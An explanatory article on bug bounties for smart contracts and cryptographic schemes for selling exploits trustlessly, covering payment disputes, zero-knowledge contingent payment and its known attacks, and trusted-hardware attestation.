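# Proof-of-exploit schemes for smart contracts and trustless bug bounties

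## How bug bounties work and why buyer and seller distrust each other

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reports of security flaws in software. Consensys Diligence's *Why Your Web3 Project Needs A Bug Bounty Program* traces the idea to 1983, when the company Hunter & Ready offered a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its operating system. Some of the largest rewards today are for flaws in programs that run on blockchains and hold other people's money. In nearly all bounties, the finder has to show the flaw before the owner decides whether to pay. Blockchain researchers have tried hardest to fix this weakness.

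In a trustless bounty, cryptography or a program's code enforces the trade, so neither side has to rely on the other's honesty. One way to build such a bounty is to start with a proof of exploit, which proves mathematically that someone knows a working attack on a stated program without revealing anything about how the attack works. Most designs are for blockchain programs, but AI developers who buy jailbreaks (inputs that make a model produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent) face a similar problem of trust.

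### Why a flaw in a smart contract is worth money

A smart contract is a program, stored on a blockchain, that holds money and runs exactly as written when someone sends it a transaction. A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers, each of which re-runs the transactions to check the results. To do this, the computers need access to every contract's code and balance, so on a public blockchain anyone can see them.

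Attackers benefit from this openness. An exploit is an input or series of inputs that makes a program do something harmful its owners did not intend. A thief looking for one in a bank's software must first get access to that software, but anyone can copy a smart contract to a laptop, try inputs against it for weeks, and send a real transaction only once something works. The exploit itself then moves the money to an address with no name on it, so the thief has no stolen goods to resell. In *Enter the Hydra*, Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues (2018) observe that a contract's balance often directly measures what an exploit against it is worth, and that some contracts held more than $1 million per line of code.

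The flaws can be small. The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, had about $150 million at stake when an attacker exploited a mistake called re-entrancy. A contract with this mistake sends a customer's money before recording that the customer's balance is zero. If the customer is a program, it can request another withdrawal when the money arrives. The contract still has the old balance on record, so it pays again, and this can repeat until the money runs out.

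Suppose a contract holds $10 million and contains a flaw of this kind. A researcher has found a short series of transactions that would send her the whole balance. The company behind the contract, usually called the project, would much rather pay her for this information than lose the deposits, so both sides would gain from a sale.

### From report to payment

She will probably go through a platform that runs bounties for many projects. Immunefi is the largest for blockchain software, and its competitors include HackenProof, Cantina and Sherlock. Immunefi's *Vulnerability Severity Classification System* by default forbids trying an attack on the live contract, so she runs it on a local fork, a private copy of the blockchain on her own machine, and sees the contract's balance fall to zero. She then submits a report that explains the flaw, along with code that reproduces the attack.

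Some platforms ask for a deposit at this point. Sherlock charges $250 per report and refunds it if the finding is valid (*Best Web3 Bug Bounties for 2027*, 2026). Platforms charge these deposits because most reports lead to nothing, and AI-written reports have added to the number. In the first half of 2026, HackenProof counted 472 reports from 217 researchers on one programme for the trading company 1inch, and nine of those reports earned a payment. Some of the other 463 may have described real flaws, since a report of an already known flaw may earn nothing, but a project that paid for reports before checking them would soon run out of money.

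The next step is triage, in which staff at the platform or the project try to reproduce the attack, discard duplicates and pass on the rest. They then rate the attack's severity. Immunefi's scale has four levels, based mostly on the attack's effect. Directly stealing users' funds, permanently freezing them and creating tokens without authority are all critical. Stealing yield that users have not yet claimed is high. A contract that fails to deliver promised returns but loses no value is low. The rater may lower the level, or reject the report, if the attack needs special privileges or "uncommon user interaction", a phrase that two people could easily read differently.

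The reward depends on how severe the flaw is. Immunefi has recommended that projects pay about 10% of the funds at risk for the worst flaws, or $1 million for the $10 million contract, though many programmes cap the reward well below that. The project pays once it accepts the finding. CertiK, a security company with its own bounty platform, aims for first contact within 48 hours of submission and payment about three weeks after acceptance. Some programmes also require proof of the researcher's identity.

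A recent case went through these steps quickly. On September 22, 2026, researchers reported a flaw in the payment engine of the XRP Ledger, a blockchain whose rules are supposed to prevent the creation of new coins. *XRPL branded 'cheap' for paying infinite XRP exploiter just $250K* (Lyon, 2026) describes how a buyer could arrange a purchase so large that the running total overflowed and wrapped round to a small number. The engine charged the buyer only that number but paid every seller in full, and the difference was new money. A fix came out three days after the report. The finders received $250,000, which the investigator ZachXBT publicly called cheap. *ZachXBT Criticizes Ripple's $250,000 Bounty for the XRP Ledger Bug* (Daodu, 2026) notes that this was the programme's maximum, so an outsider was disputing the size of the reward after the programme had paid what it advertised.

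### What bounties pay

Advertised maximums are far higher than typical payments. In November 2026 the top listing on Sherlock was $16 million, for the protocol Usual, and Cantina's *Opportunities* listed $15.5 million for the exchange Uniswap and $10 million for Reserve Protocol. According to Sherlock, the largest bounty anyone has collected in crypto is $10 million, for a flaw in the Wormhole bridge in 2022. Wormhole's current maximum is $1 million.

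Immunefi has published the fullest statistics, covering 593 programmes from January 2021 to February 2026. Projects paid $107.3 million for confirmed critical flaws in that period. The mean payment was $114,355 and the median $20,000, so a few very large awards account for much of the total. Lido's *Bug Bounty Program with Immunefi* advertises up to $2 million but had paid a little over $395,000 for 43 reports in the five years to August 2026, an average of about $9,200 each. Most valid reports concern less serious flaws, so these figures don't show bad faith, but the researcher with the $10 million exploit cannot estimate her reward from the advertised maximum.

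Stealing funds pays more than reporting the bug. Immunefi puts the median hack of 2024 and 2025 at $2.2 million and the mean at $24.5 million. The usual argument is that a legal bounty of 10% can still compete with the full amount because a thief has to launder the money and may go to prison, but this holds only if the bounty is actually paid.

### When the project does not pay

A pseudonymous researcher, al_f4lc0n, found a faulty check in the Injective blockchain that let anyone place orders in another user's name. An attacker could create a worthless token, open a market for it, and force other people's accounts to buy it at any price. The researcher estimated that more than $500 million was at risk. According to Protos's *Whitehat hacker accuses Injective of ghosting after $500M bug disclosure*, Injective fixed the flaw, went silent for three months, and then offered $50,000, which had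 not arrived when the article was published. Under the programme's published terms on Immunefi, a critical flaw could earn up to $500,000, calculated from 10% of the funds affected. This is the researcher's account, and Injective had not answered Protos's questions, so its reasons for the lower figure are unknown. By the time the argument about money began, the researcher had already disclosed the flaw and had nothing left to withhold.

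The second case is a dispute over whether a bounty existed at all. On April 28, 2026, a security startup called V12 sent THORChain, a protocol for trading between blockchains, a report of a critical flaw, with a script that demonstrated it and a patch that fixed it. When V12 asked about payment, a contact replied that the programme had ended long ago. The Defiant's *V12 Says THORChain Silently Patched Its Critical Bug* reports both sides. V12 complains that the project used its work without pay or credit. A THORChain spokesperson said the programme had closed before the report arrived, because of the volume of AI-generated submissions, and pointed to a public notice. Other pages of THORChain's documentation still mentioned a bounty. V12's evidence is screenshots that it published itself, and it may never have had a claim to payment. But it had handed over the report, script and patch before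 learning that the programme was closed. V12 then announced that it would publish attack code for other flaws that THORChain had not yet fixed, which could put users' money at risk.

In an earlier dispute, in November 2024, the researcher Luke Parker accused THORChain of withdrawing its programme from Immunefi after the platform had ruled that THORChain owed him roughly $270,000. If his account is right, a favourable ruling was not enough to get him paid.

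It is hard to tell how common such cases are. Immunefi counts about 1,238 critical flaws that researchers reported through bounty platforms and about 320 that attackers exploited. This suggests that most people who find a serious flaw and act on it report it. However, Immunefi sells bounty programmes and had to estimate its competitors' numbers, and no count can include researchers who kept quiet because they expected not to be paid.

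### Mediation, escrow and arbitration

The platforms have added several layers of protection, the first of which is mediation. Either side can ask Immunefi's staff to study the report and recommend a severity and a payment. Immunefi's *Mediation*, a help page for projects, says that the recommendation is not binding and that a project owes a reward only if it chooses to fix the flaw. The platform still has some leverage through two sanctions, which affect a project's reputation but don't transfer any money. It can expel a project that pays for a critical flaw as if it were a lesser one, and if a project disregards the recommendation, the researcher may publish the report once the flaw is fixed.

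A project can put its bounty in escrow by depositing it in an Immunefi Vault. Clifford Chance's *LCAM launches blockchain expedited arbitration rules* (2025) describes the Vault as a multi-signature contract, which pays out only when enough of its appointed key-holders approve. The project can release the funds, and an arbitrator may be able to as well. A researcher who checks the Vault before reporting a bug can confirm that the money exists, but she still can't tell whether she will receive it.

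If mediation fails and the programme has opted in to arbitration, either side can now take the dispute to the London Chamber of Arbitration and Mediation for a legally binding ruling (Tech.eu, *The bug-bounty court bringing order to DeFi*, 2025). Immunefi has also developed smart contracts to carry out these rulings on the blockchain, and in 2024 it offered $30,000 to reviewers who looked for flaws in them.

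For the $10 million contract, a funded Vault backed by arbitration would be an improvement on a promise to pay. But the researcher still has to disclose the exploit first, the project can still dispute its severity, and an arbitrator she has never met reads the exploit and decides. The scheme also covers only projects that agreed to it in advance, which are presumably not the ones most likely to cheat her.

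### The fair-exchange problem

A fair exchange is a trade in which either both sides get what they were promised or neither does. Breidenbach and colleagues write that bounties lack this fairness: the buyer does not want to pay before reviewing an exploit, and the seller does not want to risk revealing one without being paid. A shorter paper by Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues, *The Hydra Framework for Principled, Automated Bug Bounties*, adds that buyers who renege or underpay weaken the incentive for everyone, including researchers who would have dealt with honest projects.

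Two parties trading alone cannot rule out cheating by changing the order of the steps. The computer scientists Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved in 1999 that no protocol guarantees a fair exchange without a trusted third party. The core of their argument is that messages arrive one at a time, so in any exchange some message is the first to give its recipient enough to work out everything they were promised. The sender of that message does not yet have enough, because otherwise an earlier message would have been the first. The recipient can then stop replying and keep both items. Agreeing to send at the same moment does not help, since a cheat can wait for the other's message before sending their own.

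Splitting the trade into instalments means each side loses less if the other cheats, and that is enough for some goods. Exploits are hard to split up, because if the researcher reveals only which function of the contract contains the flaw, the project's engineers may find the rest in an afternoon.

She therefore needs a third party, such as an arbitrator, or something that does the same job, such as a smart contract. A smart contract can hold the project's money and release it under a fixed condition that neither side can change afterwards. Both sides must still trust the blockchain's network to run the contract correctly and include their transactions. However, everything sent to the contract is public. If the researcher submitted her exploit unencrypted, a stranger could copy it from the queue of pending transactions and use it to rob the $10 million contract.

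Kenneth Arrow described the underlying problem in 1962. A buyer cannot judge what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and then he no longer needs to buy it. A researcher who explains a flaw cannot take the explanation back the way a car dealer takes back a car after a test drive. Even an honest project team may feel that the flaw was not worth the price once they see that the fix is a single line. The researcher therefore needs a way to demonstrate the exploit's value without revealing the exploit.

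### Commitments, hash locks and zero-knowledge proofs

Attempts to provide this repeatedly use three cryptographic tools, two of which rely on hash functions. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. Computing the hash is fast, but recovering the data from the hash, or finding two pieces of data with the same hash, takes too much computation to be practical.

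A commitment is a value that fixes a secret without revealing it and lets its maker prove later what the secret was. The researcher can combine her exploit *x* with a long random string *r* and publish *c* = H(*x*, *r*), where H is the hash function. Nobody can recover *x* from *c*. When she later reveals *x* and *r*, anyone can recompute the hash, and a match shows that she had this exploit when she published *c*. The random string matters when the secret is easy to guess. If she committed to "yes" or "no" without *r*, anyone could hash both words and see which one matched. A commitment doesn't prove that the exploit works, because *x* could be any text.

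A hash lock is a payment condition that releases money to whoever reveals the secret value behind a published hash. Say the researcher encrypts her report with a key *k*, gives the project the encrypted file, and publishes *h* = H(*k*). The project puts $1 million into a contract that pays the researcher if she submits a value whose hash is *h* by Friday, and otherwise returns the money. To collect, she must submit *k* on the public blockchain, where the project can read it and decrypt the file, so payment and delivery happen together. But the contract checks only the hash of the key, not the contents of the file, so the project could pay $1 million for a file that contains no bug report.

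Closing that gap requires a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. A common illustration uses two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other is green. You want to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. You then say whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and you would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so 20 correct answers convince your friend that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

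The example also shows soundness, which means that no one can produce an accepted proof of a false statement, except with a chance small enough to ignore. In modern versions, the prover computes a file that anyone can check, with no back and forth. For the $10 million contract, the statement would be roughly: "I know a series of transactions that, run against this code in its present state, empties it into my account." A proof of that statement is a proof of exploit. It reveals only that the contract is breakable, but a project that learns this for free might pause the contract and look for the flaw itself. With the proof alone, the researcher is still unpaid and the project still lacks the exploit, so a complete sale has to tie the proof to a means of payment such as a hash lock.

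### Four questions for any scheme

The designs for buying exploits differ a good deal in their machinery. The same four questions make them comparable.

1. Who decides that the exploit is valid? In an ordinary bounty, people do, with a severity table in front of them. Automation needs a predicate, an exact, machine-checkable condition that the exploit must meet. "The balance falls" would be a poor one for the $10 million contract, since every honest withdrawal satisfies it. "The sender takes out more than she was entitled to" is closer, but someone has to write down what each user is entitled to.

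2. What makes the seller deliver? An ordinary bounty barely has to ask, because she delivers before any money moves. The question becomes serious once a scheme lets her prove first and reveal later.

3. What makes the buyer pay? Today the answer is mostly concern for reputation and the platform's threat of expulsion, with escrow and arbitration where the project has signed up for them.

4. Whom must the parties still trust? The researcher with the $10 million exploit has to trust the project, the platform's staff and perhaps an arbitrator in London. A cryptographic scheme may free her from all of them and make her depend instead on the maker of a processor, the authors of a proof system, or whoever wrote the predicate.

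## Selling a Sudoku solution for Bitcoin: zero-knowledge contingent payment

In 2011 the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell described zero-knowledge contingent payment, which combines a hash lock with a zero-knowledge proof so that a seller can collect the money only by handing over the information. Bitcoin Wiki's *Zero Knowledge Contingent Payment*, which sets out the scheme, lists things people might sell this way, including the password behind a given hash and a software exploit. For an exploit, the buyer would write a program that runs another program on a secret input and reports whether the input corrupts it. Security researchers could then sell working inputs to the software's developers without either side trusting the other.

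Nobody could carry this out in 2011 because no proof system could handle arbitrary programs at a practical speed. Gennaro, Gentry, Parno and Raykova published a much more efficient design in 2012, and other groups turned it into usable software. The first sale took place in February 2016, during the Financial Cryptography conference in Barbados. Sean Bowe, who worked on the cryptocurrency Zcash, sold Maxwell the solution to a 16 by 16 Sudoku, which uses 16 symbols instead of nine, for 0.1 bitcoin, then a little over $40. Maxwell took part from California.

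### How the sale worked

Bitcoin's payment conditions are too limited to express the rules of Sudoku, so a Bitcoin contract can't simply pay anyone who posts a correct grid. An Ethereum contract could check a grid, for a fee, but the seller would have to post the solution publicly. Maxwell's protocol checks the solution off the blockchain, so Bitcoin only has to check a hash. According to Maxwell's announcement, published by Bitcoin Core (2016), the protocol works as follows.

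1. The buyer writes a checker, a program *V* that accepts a grid only if it solves the puzzle. This takes only the rules of Sudoku, so the buyer needn't know the answer. It also fixes in advance what counts as a solution, so the two sides can't argue about that later.

2. The buyer runs a setup procedure for the proof system and sends the seller the resulting parameters. Without them, the seller cannot make a proof.

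3. The seller picks a random key *k*, encrypts the solution under it to get a ciphertext *c*, and computes the hash *h* = H(*k*). The encryption stops the buyer from reading the solution before paying.

4. The seller sends *c* and *h* with a zero-knowledge proof of this statement: "I know a key *k* such that H(*k*) = *h*, and decrypting *c* with *k* gives a grid that *V* accepts." The proof has to tie the grid to the hash, because the file might otherwise hold a real solution under some other key than the one for sale.

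5. The buyer verifies the proof and locks 0.1 bitcoin in a transaction that pays out on two conditions: a value whose hash is *h*, and the seller's signature. The signature stops a stranger from copying *k* out of the seller's pending claim and taking the money. If the seller has not claimed it after 100 blocks, roughly 17 hours, the buyer can take the money back, so a seller who disappears cannot freeze it for good.

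6. The seller claims the payment, which puts *k* on the public blockchain. The buyer reads it there and decrypts *c*.

The proof took about 20 seconds to compute on a laptop and a few milliseconds to verify. Onlookers could see a payment and a key but not the ciphertext, so they couldn't learn the solution or tell that the sale involved a Sudoku.

The developer Peter Todd had proposed Paypub, an alternative that required less computation, in 2014. The buyer sees a random sample of the data, and the seller must unlock the rest to collect the payment. This suits a large archive of documents that only a person can judge, although a seller can hide some worthless pages among the good ones. *Decentralized Fair Exchange with Advertising* (2025) describes a stricter version, in which the seller also proves that the preview matches the goods. Neither scheme suits an exploit well, because a sample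 large enough to convince the buyer could reveal the flaw.

Both sides still depend on Bitcoin's miners, who decide which transactions enter the blockchain. *4-Swap* (2025) describes how a buyer could bribe miners to leave out the seller's claim until the refund deadline passes. If the buyer has already seen *k* in the pending claim, he gets both the solution and his money back. This wouldn't be worth the trouble for $40, but a buyer trying to recover $1 million could offer large bribes. The seller can make the bribe more expensive by claiming early, because the buyer then has to keep the claim out of many more blocks.

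### How the buyer could cheat

Step 2 turned out to be the weak point. In the proof system Bowe used, someone has to choose secret random numbers, compute a long list of public parameters from them, and throw the numbers away. Anyone who keeps the numbers can forge proofs. The seller therefore can't do the setup, and bringing in an outsider would defeat the purpose of the scheme. Maxwell proposed that the buyer do it, because a buyer has no reason to fool himself with a forged proof.

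The same day, the cryptographer Sergio Demian Lerner asked on the developers' mailing list if whoever ran the setup could extract information from the proof. Maxwell replied in *The first successful Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payment* (2016) that the solution stayed secret even if the setup was malicious, barring bugs in the implementation.

This was wrong for the code that Bowe and Maxwell had used. In 2017 Campanelli, Gennaro and colleagues published a working attack in *Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited*. (Gennaro had also co-designed the 2012 proof system.) The checker can be thought of as a circuit whose wires carry numbers. Each cell of the Sudoku has one wire for every symbol it could hold. The wire for the correct symbol carries a 1, and the others carry 0. To make a proof, the seller multiplies the value on each wire by one of the buyer's parameters and adds up the results,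 along with some random terms that disguise the total.

A dishonest buyer picks one wire, say "the top left cell is 7", and sets almost all the other parameters to zero, including those for the random terms. One of the totals in the proof then depends only on that wire. If that total is zero, the cell is not a 7, and otherwise it is. A blind guess among the nine symbols reveals the cell's value one time in nine and otherwise rules out one symbol.

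As a safeguard, Bowe's program verified each proof before sending it. This stopped an earlier version of the attack, in which the rigged parameters produced a proof that failed verification. Campanelli and colleagues then set some further parameters to zero so that the rigged proof would pass, and the seller's unmodified program sent it.

One cell of a Sudoku solution isn't worth much, but a small leak about an exploit can matter more. If a wire recorded whether the attack calls a particular contract function, a buyer could learn whether it calls the most suspicious one and, if so, have engineers search that function for the bug.

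*Breaking, fixing, and extending zero-knowledge contingent payments*, Princeton CITP's plain-language account of the attack, points out that the attack does not break Maxwell's 2011 idea. A proof in this setting needs soundness to protect the buyer from a false proof, and zero knowledge to stop the buyer from getting the goods for free. Letting the buyer run the setup secured soundness but not zero knowledge.

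### Repairs, and payment for services

The seller can defend herself by checking that the buyer's parameters have the right structure. A complete check preserves zero knowledge even if the buyer chose the parameters maliciously, but it is slow. Campanelli and colleagues estimated that it needs at least seven operations for each of the circuit's roughly 115,000 constraints. At 4.5 milliseconds per operation, that comes to just over an hour. Making the proof without the check took 5.5 seconds.

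The buyer and seller can also generate the parameters together, using a protocol in which neither learns the secret numbers. In Electric Coin Company's *Pay-to-sudoku Revisited*, Bowe acknowledged the flaw and called this the most secure repair. Zcash had generated its own parameters in a similar way. For a single sale, this method is even slower, taking more than three hours, but the same two parties can reuse the parameters in later sales.

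Campanelli and colleagues developed their preferred repair while working on a separate problem, payment for services. Suppose a storage company offers to prove, for a fee, that it still holds a customer's files. Under Maxwell's protocol, the company would first give a zero-knowledge proof that it has such a proof. But the customer already learns from this that her files are safe, so she has no reason to pay. The same problem arises when a currency exchange sells proofs that it is solvent.

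Their solution, contingent service payment, hides whether the seller has anything to sell until the money moves. It uses two hash functions, the ordinary H and a second one, H′, whose outputs look just like those of H. The seller picks a random value *r* and sends the buyer a value *y*, computed by this rule:

- if the seller has a valid proof of service, *y* = H(*r*);
- if not, *y* = H′(*r*).

The seller proves that *y* follows the rule without revealing which line applied. The buyer then locks the payment to a value whose hash under H is *y*. A seller who did the work can supply *r* and collect, but one who did not would need to find some other value that H maps to *y*, which is impractical. The buyer learns whether the seller did the work only when someone claims the payment or the deadline passes without a claim.

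The same trick works for goods if the key *k* replaces *r*. The buyer of a Sudoku solution then can't tell before paying whether the ciphertext holds a solution or garbage. Campanelli and colleagues argued that a proof system with witness indistinguishability, a weaker form of secrecy, would be enough. This property guarantees that if several secrets would make a statement true, the proof doesn't reveal which one the prover used. They also believed that a few quick checks on the buyer's parameters would secure it. The whole sale would take about two minutes, compared with one minute for the insecure original.

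Both parts of this argument failed two years later. Fuchsbauer (2019) showed in *WI is Not Enough* that a buyer can pass the quick checks and still cheat by altering a single parameter, so that the seller's proof is valid only if a chosen wire carries 0. The buyer learns whether it does by checking whether the proof verifies. A seller who tests the proof first and stops replying when it fails still reveals that the wire does not carry 0.

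Fuchsbauer's other objection would apply even if the checks were perfect. Witness indistinguishability protects a secret only when at least two secrets fit the statement. Here the buyer has a particular ciphertext and *y*, and in practice only one key fits them. Fuchsbauer illustrated this with a contrived proof system that attaches the solution, in plain text, to every proof for which a solution exists. It satisfies the definition of witness indistinguishability because there is no second key to compare, yet it reveals the solution. The payment scheme for services had the same problem, because a buyer could learn without paying whether the seller had provided the service.

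In *WI is Almost Enough*, Nguyen, Ambrona and Abe (2020) defined a somewhat stronger property, trapdoor subversion witness indistinguishability, and proved that the repaired protocol for goods is secure if the proof system has it. The protocol's logic was therefore sound, but it needed a better proof system than its designers had thought. The quick checks do not guarantee even the weaker property, so most of the speed advantage disappears.

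Later designs try to avoid the setup. In *Algebraic Zero Knowledge Contingent Payment*, Gomez-Martinez, Vasilopoulos and colleagues have the seller prove separately that the item is valid and that the key on sale opens it. A shared commitment ensures that both proofs are about the same item. The proof about the key never needs a secret setup, and the proof about the item can avoid one if the item has a simple mathematical form, like a digital signature. Gomez-Martinez and colleagues expect that something as irregular as a Sudoku may still need the older kind of proof system, and an exploit is far more irregular. Some newer general-purpose systems also need no secret setup, so a seller who uses one avoids this line of attack.

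### The buyer's option to walk away

Even with a perfect proof system, the buyer doesn't have to go through with step 5. By then the seller has found the solution, encrypted it and proved it valid, while the buyer has spent only a few milliseconds verifying the proof. The buyer can leave or offer half the price they discussed. Bitcoin Core's announcement lists the need for this back and forth as one of the scheme's two main limitations, along with the slowness of the proofs. A buyer can't publish an offer that any seller may accept.

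Once the buyer has locked the money, the seller has the option instead. She can wait until just before the deadline to claim it, or never claim it, and the buyer can't use the funds in the meantime. *4-Swap* calls this griefing. The Bitcoin Wiki suggests having the seller add some of her own money to the locked payment, so that delaying ties up her funds too.

A buyer who commits the money before any seller appears gives up the option to back out. Todd had already tried a crude form of this, offering bitcoins to anyone who found two inputs with the same hash under certain standard functions. The claimant had to publish the inputs to collect, so a miner who saw the claim could copy them into his own transaction and take the reward.

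In 2014 Kumaresan and Bentov, in *How to Use Bitcoin to Incentivize Correct Computations*, designed a bounty that prevents such theft and also keeps the solution private. The buyer publishes one message and then does nothing more until someone collects. The design relies on witness encryption, which locks a message so that only someone who knows a solution to a stated problem can open it. The buyer's message contains:

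- the money, locked under conditions that miners can check;
- a scrambled version of the checker, which works only on coded inputs;
- a signing key and a code book for writing solutions in coded form, both under witness encryption.

A solver uses her solution to unlock the signing key and the code book. She encodes the solution with the code book, signs a claim that names her own address, and publishes both. Miners run the scrambled checker on the encoded solution and verify the signature before releasing the money. The buyer can decode the solution because he made the code book, but everyone else sees meaningless strings. Nobody can redirect the payment without the signing key.

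The theory works, but practical tools for it don't exist. Kumaresan and Bentov describe witness encryption as inefficient and the assumption behind their version as heavy. Bitcoin's payment conditions also could not run the scrambled checker. Kumaresan and Bentov further assume that the buyer's message is an honest bounty, or that the buyer proves it is. They sketch a simpler variant that gives the first solver a head start of perhaps 30 minutes over anyone who copies her, but it makes the solution public, which would be disastrous for an exploit against a contract that still holds money.

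Campanelli and colleagues outline a more direct approach for blockchains with richer contracts. The buyer publishes an encryption key and funds a contract that pays anyone who submits an item encrypted under that key, together with a proof that the item passes the checker. Submitting the item also delivers it, so the sale needs no hash lock and no negotiation. But the contract has to verify the proof itself, and Ethereum charges a fee for every computation. Researchers have since also moved the checking into trusted hardware, or done it only if someone complains. *PriME-Deal* (2026), a protocol for trading data, relies on complaints. The seller reveals the key, and the payment goes through unless the buyer challenges the key within a short period.

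### When the item is an exploit

The researcher with the $10 million contract could try Maxwell's protocol in its original form. She contacts the project privately, and they agree on a price of $1 million and on a checker. The checker runs a series of transactions on a copy of the contract from a particular moment and accepts them if her account ends up with money she wasn't entitled to. She encrypts her exploit, proves that it passes, and sends the project the encrypted file. The project locks $1 million, and she collects it by revealing the key.

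This solves several problems with ordinary bounties. The project can't fix the flaw and then go silent, because it can't read the exploit until she has been paid. It also can't see a one-line fix and decide the finding was worth only $50,000, because it agreed to the price beforehand. Neither side needs a platform's staff or an arbitrator to rule on the exploit. But both rely on the miners to include her claim, on the proof software having no serious bugs, on a setup that neither of them has rigged, and above all on the checker.

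A Sudoku checker is easy to write. It verifies that every row, column and box contains each symbol once and that the grid matches the clues. An exploit is much harder to define. A checker that is too loose would accept ordinary withdrawals, and one that is too strict would reject an attack that permanently freezes everyone's deposits but sends the researcher no money. A human reviewer would notice either mistake. The proof system must also be able to run a real Ethereum contract, a technical problem that zkPoEX later addressed.

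Negotiating the checker can also reveal what kind of flaw the researcher has found, for example if she asks for a condition about frozen deposits. A project could avoid this by publishing its conditions before anyone comes forward, so that a researcher could test her exploit against them in private.

The other difficulty is that merely knowing that an exploit exists is valuable, unlike knowing that a Sudoku has a solution. Campanelli and colleagues give the example of a software company that learns from the seller's proof that its unreleased product has a bug. It can delay the release and avoid the damage without buying the details. The project behind the $10 million contract could likewise move the deposits to a new contract without paying the researcher.

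Contingent service payment was partly meant for this case. The project would receive a ciphertext and a value *y*, and it would not know whether the researcher had a real exploit until she claimed the money. But it would have to lock $1 million for every stranger who made the same offer, and most of them would probably have nothing, as with ordinary bounty reports. Requiring a deposit from the seller would discourage frivolous offers, but it would also burden honest researchers with little money. A stranger's willingness to put down a large deposit would also already give the project reason to worry. A single funded bounty, open to anyone with a valid proof, avoids locking money separately for each offer.

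Outsiders can also learn from the payment. Abadi, Murdoch and Zacharias (2022), in *Recurring Contingent Service Payment*, point out that anyone can see from payments on a public blockchain whether a seller's proof succeeded, and that the size of the deposit can reveal what the sale was about. They were writing about file storage, where the news might hurt a company's share price. If a project is known to pay its bounties from a particular address, thieves who see a $1 million payment from it can infer that the contract probably has a critical flaw, perhaps hours before the fix is ready. The design by Gomez-Martinez and colleagues would help, because its payments look like ordinary transfers.

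Finally, the researcher still has her copy of the exploit after the sale, and the contract remains vulnerable until the project fixes it. She could collect the $1 million and then use the exploit to steal the $10 million, or sell it to someone who would. Contingent payment guarantees that the project receives a working exploit, but relies on the researcher's honesty or fear of prosecution to keep her from using it.

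## Selling exploits through trusted hardware

Maxwell's protocol needs a proof that the goods are real, and a proof about a running program is much harder to make than one about a Sudoku. The most direct method needs a separate mathematical model of the processor and the entire memory for each step of the program. According to Trail of Bits' *Reinventing Vulnerability Disclosure using Zero-knowledge Proofs* (2020), a proof about an exploit that runs 100 instructions with only 50 MB of memory would need a circuit of at least 5 GB. Better methods exist, but in the mid-2010s they were slow and awkward. Intel had just begun selling processors that could run a program and sign a statement of the result, which offered a shortcut.

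### Enclaves and attestation

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor that runs code and signs a statement of which code ran and what it output. On an ordinary computer, whoever controls the operating system can read and change any program's data. Intel's SGX encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks the operating system from accessing it, so even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to see or alter the computation.

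The signed statement is called an attestation. To make one, the processor hashes the program in the enclave, runs it, and signs the hash and output together with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine processor and that the hash matches the program they expected. In *SGX Secure Enclaves in Practice*, Aumasson compares an attestation to a certificate that endorses a program instead of a public key. Pass, Shi and Tramèr's *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* describes a version in which the signature shows that a genuine processor made it but not which one, so a researcher could use it without revealing her identity.

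Suppose the project behind the $10 million contract publishes a checker. The researcher loads it into an enclave on her own computer, feeds in her transactions, and sends the project an attestation that the checker accepted them. The project learns that she has an exploit but nothing about how it works. The attestation serves the same purpose as a zero-knowledge proof, but its soundness depends on Intel's hardware.

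### Why a leaking enclave can still prove something

Enclaves leak information about the data they handle through side channels such as timing, memory use and power draw. These vary with the data, and an attacker on the same machine can measure them. Security researchers had found several side channels in SGX within a year or so of its release.

In *Sealed-Glass Proofs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2017) assumed the worst case, in which the enclave's operator can see everything inside it, including the input, every intermediate value and any random numbers. The operator still can't change the computation, and the processor's signing key stays secret. The title compares such an enclave to a sealed glass box, which people can see into but not reach into.

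An enclave that leaks data to its operator is still good enough for selling an exploit, because the operator is the researcher selling it, and she already knows anything that leaks. The project is elsewhere and sees only the signed output, so the exploit stays secret from the party she is selling it to. The researcher also can't fake a result without the signing key or a way to interfere with the checker.

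This approach fails if the enclave has to hide something from its own operator. A bidder who ran a sealed-bid auction on their own machine could read everyone else's bids, and a researcher who tested a jailbreak on theirs could copy the developer's private model. When the enclave has no such secrets, the chip's designers have much less to protect. Pass and colleagues point out that only the code that signs attestations has to resist side-channel attacks, and every other program can leak.

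### Joining the enclave to a payment

An enclave can't guarantee a fair exchange by itself, because its operator can always disconnect it from the network. Pass and colleagues proved that if only one party has a secure processor, fair exchange is impossible in general, even if the processor has a clock that its owner can't tamper with.

Fair exchange becomes possible if both parties have such processors. The two enclaves swap the secrets over an encrypted channel, and each is set to release the secret it receives to its owner only at a very distant time. They then take turns sending acknowledgements, each of which halves the recipient's remaining wait. If a dishonest party cuts the connection and gets the other's secret by round *r*, the honest party gets the secret she is owed by round 2*r* at the latest.

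With a smart contract, only the seller needs special hardware. *Airtnt* (Al-Bassam, Król and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple version for people who rent out computing time. It would work as follows for the $10 million contract.

1. The researcher runs the agreed checker in her enclave, with the exploit as input.
2. If the exploit passes, the enclave picks a random key *k*, encrypts the exploit under it, and outputs the ciphertext and the hash H(*k*). The attestation covers both, so she can't swap in another file or another key.
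3. The project checks the attestation and locks $1 million in a contract that pays whoever reveals the value behind H(*k*).
4. She reveals *k* and collects the money, and the project decrypts the exploit.

This scheme is Maxwell's hash lock with an attestation in place of the proof. It has no setup parameters for a dishonest buyer to rig. The checker can be an ordinary program, such as an existing Ethereum simulator, and runs at close to normal speed.

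As in Maxwell's protocol, the project could still walk away at step 3. Funding the bounty in advance prevents this but allows other kinds of cheating. A buyer may withdraw the money when a valid claim appears, and a seller may tie up the bounty with claims that she never completes. Tramèr and colleagues built a complete bounty platform, with an SGX enclave and a smart contract, and designed it to resist both.

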